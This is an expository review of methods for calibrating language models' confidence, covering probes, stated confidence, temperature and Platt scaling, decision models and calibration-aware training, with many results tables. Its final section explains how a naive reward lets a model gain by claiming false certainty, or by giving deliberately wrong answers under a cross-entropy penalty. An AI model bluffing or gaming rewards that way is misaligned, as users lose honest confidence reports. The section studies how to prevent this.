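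They asked three models to state their confidence before answering. They also trained a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the success rate from the network's internal activations on the question. The table gives the capability Brier score (lower is better) for two of the three models. The first column of figures gives the score for always answering 0.5, calculated from the paper's random baseline.

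| Model | Test | Always 0.5 | Stated confidence | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME | 0.197 | 0.409 | 0.473 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.181 | 0.120 | 0.244 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 0.223 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME | 0.154 | 0.058 | 0.145 | 0.097 |

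Stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b beat a constant 0.5 on all seven of the paper's tests, but for Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B it did so on only three. Whether asking a model for its confidence works therefore depends heavily on the model. The probe was more consistent and takes less compute than generating a single token, but it requires labelled training questions and access to the model's internals.

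The distinction matters for systems that try a question several times. If one wrong response is used as the forecast, it predicts failure however many more attempts the model gets. On MATH-500 with Qwen3 8B, the mean squared error of such forecasts rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64 attempts, while the error of the probe's forecasts fell from 0.047 to 0.013.

### A comparison of methods

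*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods of estimating confidence on models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The tests covered trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming. The overall ranking averages seven measures over four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The top two methods, Deg and EigV, measure agreement by scoring how similar the sampled answers are to one another. Sequence probability came next, ahead of P(True) and stated confidence.

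A method can rank high overall and still be poorly calibrated, because four of the seven measures depend only on how well its scores order the answers. The best methods still had very high ECEs. The table shows results for the smaller of the two Qwen3 models tested, with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.503 | 0.833 |
| Sequence probability | 0.524 | 0.562 |
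| P(True) | 0.507 | 0.578 |
| Stated confidence | 0.631 | 0.542 |

On GSM8K, the model solved very few problems without written steps, and the similarity of its answers greatly overstated its chance of being right. Deg may be a good way to choose which answers to check first, but its raw score can't be used as a probability for this model.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *CALIBER* distinguishes a model's confidence before the reasoning, which concerns whether it can solve the question, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. These correspond closely to capability calibration and response calibration.

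Reasoning can also change which method works best. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Sequence probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, but agreement did with reasoning. With reasoning, the ECE of sequence probability got worse in most cases, for example from 0.047 to 0.200 for one model on visual mathematics problems, while the ECE of agreement improved in all 16 cases that the paper compares.

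A likely cause is that the reasoning the model has just written almost determines its answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts lead to the answer 12 and half to 15. After any one chain of reasoning, the model may assign its conclusion a probability of 0.99, but agreement over many chains would be 0.5. Reasoning doesn't always improve the calibration of agreement-based confidence, though. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, it made base models underconfident.

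The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. Tian and colleagues found no improvement when they told models to reason step by step. But in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), models trained to reason did much better than ordinary chat models.

One study tested eleven models, since superseded, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the error varied with difficulty: most models were overconfident on hard logic problems from law-school admission tests and underconfident on easier science questions. This hard-easy effect, also seen in people, arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

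LifeEval is a test designed to control difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probability is calculated from US life tables, so the model's confidence can be compared with an exact number instead of a noisy count of right answers.

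| Model | Type | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.637 | 0.533 | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.572 | 0.544 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.598 | 0.545 | 0.085 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.029 |
| Average of six | Chat | 0.665 | 0.528 | 0.150 |
| Average of five | Reasoning | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.037 |

The guesses were almost equally good, so better accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. The reasoning models adjusted their confidence far more to each question's difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, hardly adjusted its confidence at all and had an ECE of 0.267. The prompt told all the models to work step by step, so the difference probably comes from how they were built, not just from whether they wrote out their reasoning.

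LifeEval may make reasoning models look better calibrated than they are, because a model that has learned roughly how long people live can calculate the probability it has to state, but it can't calculate its chance of recalling a date incorrectly. The study also calculates ECE in a slightly unusual way, using ten equal-width bins plus an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1, which keeps answers given with full confidence separate from answers at 0.95.

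### Published figures for frontier models

The newest published figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Its calibration error is a root-mean-square error based on the confidence a model states with its answer. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results for named models from February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Root-mean-square calibration error |
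|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 0.67 |

In the leaderboard's autumn 2026 version, the most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.39. The next two models answered 46.5% and 46.4% correctly, but their calibration errors were 0.20 and 0.51. Sonnet 5.5 was next at 46.1%, but its calibration error was not published. When Scale first released the test, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 0.80.

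Root-mean-square error is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model with an error of 0.20 had a mean confidence of at most 0.67. Its stated confidence is still too unreliable to take at face value, but comparing it with the neighbouring model shows that models of the same ability can differ greatly in calibration.

The test is likely to make models look worse calibrated than they are in ordinary use. Its creators accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on such questions. Some reference answers are also wrong, so a model that answers one of those questions correctly with high confidence counts as overconfident. A 2025 investigation suggested that this problem could affect around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

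The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages miscalibration on this test with five other measures, such as resistance to attacks and willingness to deceive. A user therefore can't judge from a model's overall score how far to trust its stated confidence.

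## Can instruction-tuned models be recalibrated with the same methods?

Temperature scaling needs only a fixed list of options and a logit for each, so it also works on an instruction-tuned model that answers with an option letter. Decision models are the closest test of this. They return a probability for every option without writing text, as a fine-tuned encoder does, but many are built on instruction-tuned language models. Several came out in September and October 2026, and the best known is TypeSafe's Jev.

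### Temperatures of six and seven

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, turned four instruction-tuned models into decision models without training them. They read the probabilities of the option letters and fitted one temperature for each of three types of question: choosing an option, answering yes or no, and picking a level on a scale, such as how urgent a support ticket is. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, put 99.99% of its next-token probability on the option letters, so rescaling its probabilities over those letters alone changed them very little.

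The fitted temperatures for Gemma were 6.0 for choices and 7.2 for the other two types. With two options, a temperature of 6 lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.76. Desai and Durrett's encoders needed a temperature of at most 1.39 in-domain.

Geuter and colleagues measured the effect with Capability, a score out of 100 that averages two others, Intelligence and Calibration. Intelligence is accuracy on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, with more weight on harder questions. Calibration is mainly $100\,(1 - \text{ECE}/0.5)$, so an ECE of 0.05 gives 90. The table shows both scores for Gemma before and after scaling.

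| Question type | Intelligence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 84.5 → 84.5 | 58.6 → 84.0 |
| Yes or no | 77.0 → 77.0 | 79.7 → 90.5 |
| Level on a scale | 64.5 → 54.1 | 72.9 → 87.6 |
| Average | 75.3 → 71.9 | 70.4 → 87.4 |

Capability rose from 72.9 to 79.6, close to Jev's 80.1. On the hard choice questions, which determine the first calibration score, ECE fell from about 0.21 to 0.08.

The intelligence score fell on the third type of question, even though temperature scaling never changes the most probable option, because the scorer uses the average level, weighted by the model's probabilities. A high temperature moves this average towards the middle of the scale. If a model gives levels 0 to 3 the probabilities 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the average level is 2.8. Scaling the same probabilities at a temperature of 7.2 lowers it to 1.7. Anyone who uses such averages should check them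 again after scaling.

One temperature per type also can't suit every question of that type. Gemma correctly answers all 160 of the test's questions about negation, but scaling made it underconfident on them, and its Capability there fell from 100 to 94.3.

Another option is to use the base model, which is often already well calibrated. With the same plain prompt, Gemma's base model had a mean confidence 1.6 points below its accuracy, while the tuned model's was 14.7 points above. But the base model was much less accurate. Its Capability was 64.0 after scaling, compared with 78.9 for the tuned model, so recalibrating the tuned model was the better choice.

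### Fine-tuning, then scaling

Geuter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, using cross-entropy on 261,561 questions. Many of the targets were probabilities from another language model or from human votes, not single labels. Gemma's Capability rose to 89.0, with 83.5 for intelligence and 94.5 for calibration. This result still includes temperature scaling, but the temperatures were only 1.1 to 1.6, much closer to those of a fine-tuned encoder.

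Geuter and colleagues found that longer training eventually harmed calibration, as Chen and colleagues found with encoders. Intelligence kept rising until 2,400 training steps, but the calibration score peaked at 1,500 steps and then fell from 94.2 to 91.8 by step 3,000. They fitted new temperatures at every checkpoint, so temperature scaling did not prevent the decline.

The 9.4-point gain was measured on a test set that the researchers built themselves and used to choose some training settings. A quarter of its questions come from programs that also generated part of the training data. Leaving the program-generated data out of training reduced the gain by 1.8 points.

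Fine-tuning hardly changed Gemma's accuracy on seven public datasets (88.4% before, 88.2% after). On the six with definite labels, its average ECE fell from 0.077 to 0.062, but Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 0.052 to 0.064. Some of these datasets are very small. On the smallest, which has 56 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 85% accuracy would on average have an ECE of at least 0.038. The clearest improvement on public data was on six general-knowledge tests, where Gemma's ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.035, although the training data included practice questions from four of them.

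Well-calibrated confidence can also show when to use more computation. In one version, the system writes out reasoning only if its first answer has low confidence. Gemma's Capability rose from 89.0 to 92.5 when it reasoned on 16.5% of the questions.

The software that serves the released models moves any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so a probability of 0.55 reaches the user as 0.801. It probably does this because JevBench, a public leaderboard, counts yes-or-no answers in this range as wrong. Anyone who needs probabilities for decisions should turn this rule off.

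### Do other losses help?

Geuter and colleagues compared losses by freezing a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, and training only a new output layer. The table gives the average ECE on the six public datasets. MMCE is the smooth calibration penalty that Xiao and colleagues also tested in 2022.

| Loss | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Brier loss | 0.093 | 0.094 |
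| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| Cross-entropy + MMCE | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Cross-entropy towards softened labels | 0.083 | 0.082 |

No loss beat cross-entropy by more than 0.01 after scaling. Focal loss doubled the ECE before scaling and reduced accuracy by 2.1 points. This fits Komisarenko and Kull's account that focal loss lowers confidence and so helps only if overfitting has raised it. An output layer on a frozen model has little room to overfit, so the result might differ if the whole model were trained. Most of the losses also had only one training run.

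### Decision models against fine-tuned encoders

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* makes the most direct comparison with encoders. It tests three decision models and two encoders on sorting social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear, using ten datasets in five languages. The decision models were not trained on these datasets, while the encoders were fine-tuned either on the dataset being tested or on a different one.

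| System | ECE as returned | ECE after scaling | Brier score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.292 |
| tabularisai, same dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO, same dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.267 |
| tabularisai, other dataset | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, other dataset | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.372 |

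Before temperature scaling, all three decision models were better calibrated than the encoders. After scaling, they had no detectable advantage in ECE over encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset. The initial difference arose because the encoders were more overconfident, needing an average temperature of 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI Decisions. Strands Decider was slightly underconfident and needed a temperature of 0.8, so a rule that only allows temperatures of at least 1 would have left it uncorrected.

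The researchers fitted each temperature on one half of a test set and applied it to the other half. This treats all the systems alike, but it assumes the user has labelled posts from the target source. Without such posts, the encoders fine-tuned on another dataset still had ECEs of 0.10 to 0.12 after scaling, higher than those of the uncorrected decision models. A user without labelled posts from the target source would therefore get better probabilities from a decision model. The encoders fine-tuned on another dataset were also much less accurate, which explains why their Brier scores stayed high even with a well-chosen temperature.

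Part of the decision models' good calibration comes from their training. Strands Decider and the general model Qwen3.5-2B have the same base model. When the researchers scored the four emotion names with Qwen, its ECE was 0.104 before scaling and 0.058 after, compared with 0.088 and 0.037 for Strands Decider.

Two commercial systems, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, round their probabilities to two decimals, which slightly complicates recalibration because an unlikely option can have a probability of exactly 0. Temperature scaling cannot raise a zero, and cross-entropy is infinite if that option is correct. The study replaced zeros with 0.005. With other replacements between 0.001 and 0.01, Jev's ECE after scaling ranged from 0.038 to 0.051, so differences of 0.01 between these systems mean little.

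### Correcting a stated confidence

Many chatbots give users no option probabilities, only a confidence in words or numbers. Temperature scaling can still adjust a stated confidence $c$ by treating "right" and "wrong" as two labels:

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

A stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 at $T=2$. As $T$ grows, it approaches 0.5 but never goes below it.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested this on ratings of text, such as how polite or hateful a message is on a scale from 0 to 100. A rating counted as right if it was within a set distance, such as 10 points, of the human rating. The models stated the probability that their rating was that close. One of the nine datasets, FOMC, contains sentences from meetings of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee.

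| Model | Data | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | FOMC | 0.222 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5-nano | FOMC | 0.248 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5-mini | Average of nine | 0.533 | 0.256 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5-nano | Average of nine | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.023 |

The good result for GPT-5-mini on FOMC is an exception. On average, temperature scaling left an ECE of about 0.25 for both models, while Platt scaling reduced it to nearly zero.

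The limit of 0.5 explains most of this difference. If a model is right 25% of the time and always states a high confidence, the best temperature is infinite. Every confidence then becomes 0.5, which leaves an ECE of 0.25. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can lower the confidence to 0.25. The Brier scores support this explanation, since GPT-5-mini's average after temperature scaling was 0.249 and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. On ratings of argument quality, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.462, which suggests that only about 4% of its ratings were close enough to count as right.

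GPT-5-nano's result on FOMC needs another explanation, because its Brier score after scaling was 0.328, worse than if its confidence had always been 0.5. The fitted temperature evidently didn't suit the test sentences.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling. They argue that Platt scaling pushes most confidences close to the average accuracy, so the confidences no longer help tell good ratings from bad ones, and that high Brier scores show this. But in their own averages, Platt scaling had lower Brier scores than temperature scaling (0.157 against 0.249 for GPT-5-mini). Platt scaling also keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as its multiplier is positive. If the corrected confidences are nearly all the same, the stated confidences probably contained little information about which ratings were right.

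That lack of information matters for research. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's ratings of the FOMC sentences to estimate how strongly the committee's stance follows changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's ratings, and 0.026 with only the ratings whose stated confidence was above 90%. Filtering by confidence moved the estimate further from the human-label result, and recalibrating the confidence scores couldn't have made the retained sentences a better sample.

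They also trained a BERT classifier to reproduce GPT-5-nano's ratings, using the stated confidence as the target probability. This needs no human labels, while Platt scaling used up to 1,000 per dataset. The classifier lowered the average ECE from 0.403 to 0.228, a much smaller reduction than with Platt scaling. Its average Brier score was 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give.

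### Why one temperature doesn't suit every task

A classifier fine-tuned for one task needs one temperature, but people use the same instruction-tuned model for thousands of tasks. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option a logit 6 higher than the only alternative, so its confidence is always 0.998. The correct temperature is 2.0 for a task where the model is right 95% of the time and 7.1 for a task where it is right 70% of the time. Swapping the two temperatures would make the model underconfident by 0.25 on the first task and overconfident by 0.25 on the second.

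Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured this with four open models that had been through preference training. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from exams in medicine, science and other subjects. For the middle column, they fitted the temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written responses.

| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from similar questions |
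|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca worsened calibration for two of the four models, while one fitted on similar questions worked well for all four. The Alpaca test is severe because the form of the answers changed as well as the subject.

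A shared temperature can work when the tasks are more alike. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on several separate tasks for an early model trained with human feedback. It also cautions that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

Borrowed temperatures are riskier for a system that is already fairly well calibrated. When Geuter and colleagues applied their procedure to Jev, its Capability fell from 80.1 to 78.8. Two of their fine-tuned Qwen models had some fitted temperatures below 1, and using the fitted temperatures also lowered those models' scores. Geuter and colleagues therefore raised every temperature below 1 to 1.

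### Predicting the temperature

*Thermometer* (2024) replaces the fixed temperature with a small network that predicts one for each task. The network takes the features that the language model computes for a question and outputs a temperature. Each training step adjusts the small network to lower the loss on a batch of questions from one of many labelled tasks, chosen at random. The language model doesn't change. For a new task, the method averages the predicted temperatures over unlabelled questions from that task. This can only work if a task's features indicate how overconfident the model will be on it, so a task unlike all the training tasks could still get the wrong temperature.

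*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for every token. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model can be almost certain of "of" and still get "Canberra" wrong, so the two words may need different corrections. The more flexible methods for classifiers aren't practical here. For example, matrix scaling would have to fit 10 billion multipliers for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

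Calibrating the probability of each token doesn't necessarily calibrate the probability of a whole answer. Temperature scaling can even change which complete answer is most probable. Suppose a model's first word is "John" with probability 0.7 and "Madison" with probability 0.3, and "Adams" follows "John" with probability 0.6. "John Adams" then has a probability of 0.42, against 0.30 for "Madison". At a temperature of 2, "John Adams" falls to 0.33 and "Madison" rises to 0.40. Temperature scaling is therefore guaranteed to preserve the top answer when a model chooses from a list of options, but not when it writes the answer token by token.

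Mattei and Loureiro note that most people know temperature as a setting they adjust by hand to control how varied generated text is. Nobody fits that setting to labelled data, so turning it up doesn't calibrate a chatbot.

### Using the base model as a guide

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit the temperature without any labels. They rely on the base model's better calibration:

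1. Put unlabelled questions to both the base model and the tuned model.
2. Keep only the questions on which both choose the same option.
3. Choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on those questions.

The second step matters because the base model's confidence refers to its own answer. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, while the tuned model gives B 0.95 and splits the rest evenly among the other three options. Raising the temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for B down only towards 0.25, an even share, so the closest match to the base model's 0.2 is at infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues found that such disagreements pushed the temperature so high that the tuned model became underconfident.

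The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Model | No correction | Fitted to the base model | Fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method did about as well as ordinary temperature scaling with labels, but the labelled version was at a disadvantage because it fitted a separate temperature for each subject on only about 27 questions. Much of the remaining error is noise. Many subjects have only about 100 test questions, and with that few, even a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.07 if its confidences were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

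The method can use a base model other than the one the tuned model was built from. This is useful for commercial systems, whose base models are rarely public. GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B's base model as a guide, and to about 0.08 with two smaller base models. The method also reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 for a supervised-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.251 to 0.054 for a preference-trained version.

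Even a well-calibrated base model is an imperfect guide. An answer is more likely to be right when two models agree on it, so the base model's confidence will often be too low on the questions that the method keeps. The tuned model is probably less accurate on the questions that the method leaves out. These two errors have opposite effects and may partly cancel, but they aren't guaranteed to.

### Training the weights and the temperature together

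Jin and colleagues suspected that some models have no temperature that works everywhere, and that training could give them one. Their method, CALM, alternates between two steps. The first adjusts a multiplier and an added number for every token in the vocabulary, so as to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions. The second trains the model's weights with cross-entropy while those adjustments are in place, which is meant to stop the first step from making the model uncertain about everything.

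They compared CALM with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which continues training with a loss that includes a calibration term. Xiao, Hou and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 to undo the damage from preference training. The table shows results on the exam questions after training on Alpaca.

| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, calibration-aware fine-tuning | ECE, CALM | Accuracy, before → after CALM |
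|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

CALM lowered ECE for every model, whereas calibration-aware fine-tuning raised it for two. Several of the same researchers developed both methods, so calibration-aware fine-tuning's poor results probably don't reflect unfamiliarity with it. But Mistral's accuracy fell by eight points with CALM, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs.

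When the training questions resembled the test questions, ordinary temperature scaling gave better calibration than CALM, with ECEs of 0.022 to 0.059 compared with 0.038 to 0.253. Calibration-aware fine-tuning had ECEs of about 0.24 in this setting, although it raised accuracy, for example from 44.7% to 56.4% for Vicuna. A developer with labelled questions from the target task therefore has little reason to use CALM for calibration alone.

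Unlike minimising a proper scoring rule, maximising entropy also doesn't naturally stop at the true probabilities. It lowers an overconfident model's confidence, but whether it does so by the right amount depends on the settings. Jin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest ECE, which requires labels to measure.

### Rewards that make bluffing costly

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state a confidence along with its answer. The reward then determines whether honesty pays. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence $q$. If the reward is $q$ for a right answer and $-q$ for a wrong one, the expected reward is

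$$pq - (1-p)q = (2p-1)\,q.$$

For any $p$ above 0.5, this is highest at $q = 1$. A model that is 70% sure earns the most by claiming certainty.

A reward based on the Brier score removes this incentive. Give one point for a right answer, and subtract the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome:

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The average score is highest at $q = p$. With $p = 0.7$, a stated confidence of 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, and a stated confidence of 1 scores 0.40. A model that states $q = p$ scores $p^2$ on average, so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

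The Brier penalty is safer here than a cross-entropy penalty, although both are proper scoring rules. With cross-entropy, a model that accurately reports 50% confidence would get an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. It could get a reward of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, and under it an attempt with accurately reported confidence always gets at least as much reward on average as a deliberately wrong answer.

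A Brier-based reward applies only to the confidence that the model states, so it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities the model assigns to option letters will be calibrated. It also encourages honest confidence only on questions like those in training.

Geuter and colleagues tried a reward that lets the model abstain. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 0.75. They combined this reward with cross-entropy to train the output layer of the frozen Qwen3.5-4B. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points and ECE before scaling fell from 0.092 to 0.076, but after scaling it was 0.094, no better than with cross-entropy alone. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on which side of 0.75 the probability falls, so distinguishing 0.80 from 0.99 does not increase it.

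TypeSafe says it trained Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but hasn't published the method. On the public datasets, Jev's average ECE was 0.066, compared with 0.062 for the Gemma model that Geuter and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and then corrected with fitted temperatures.
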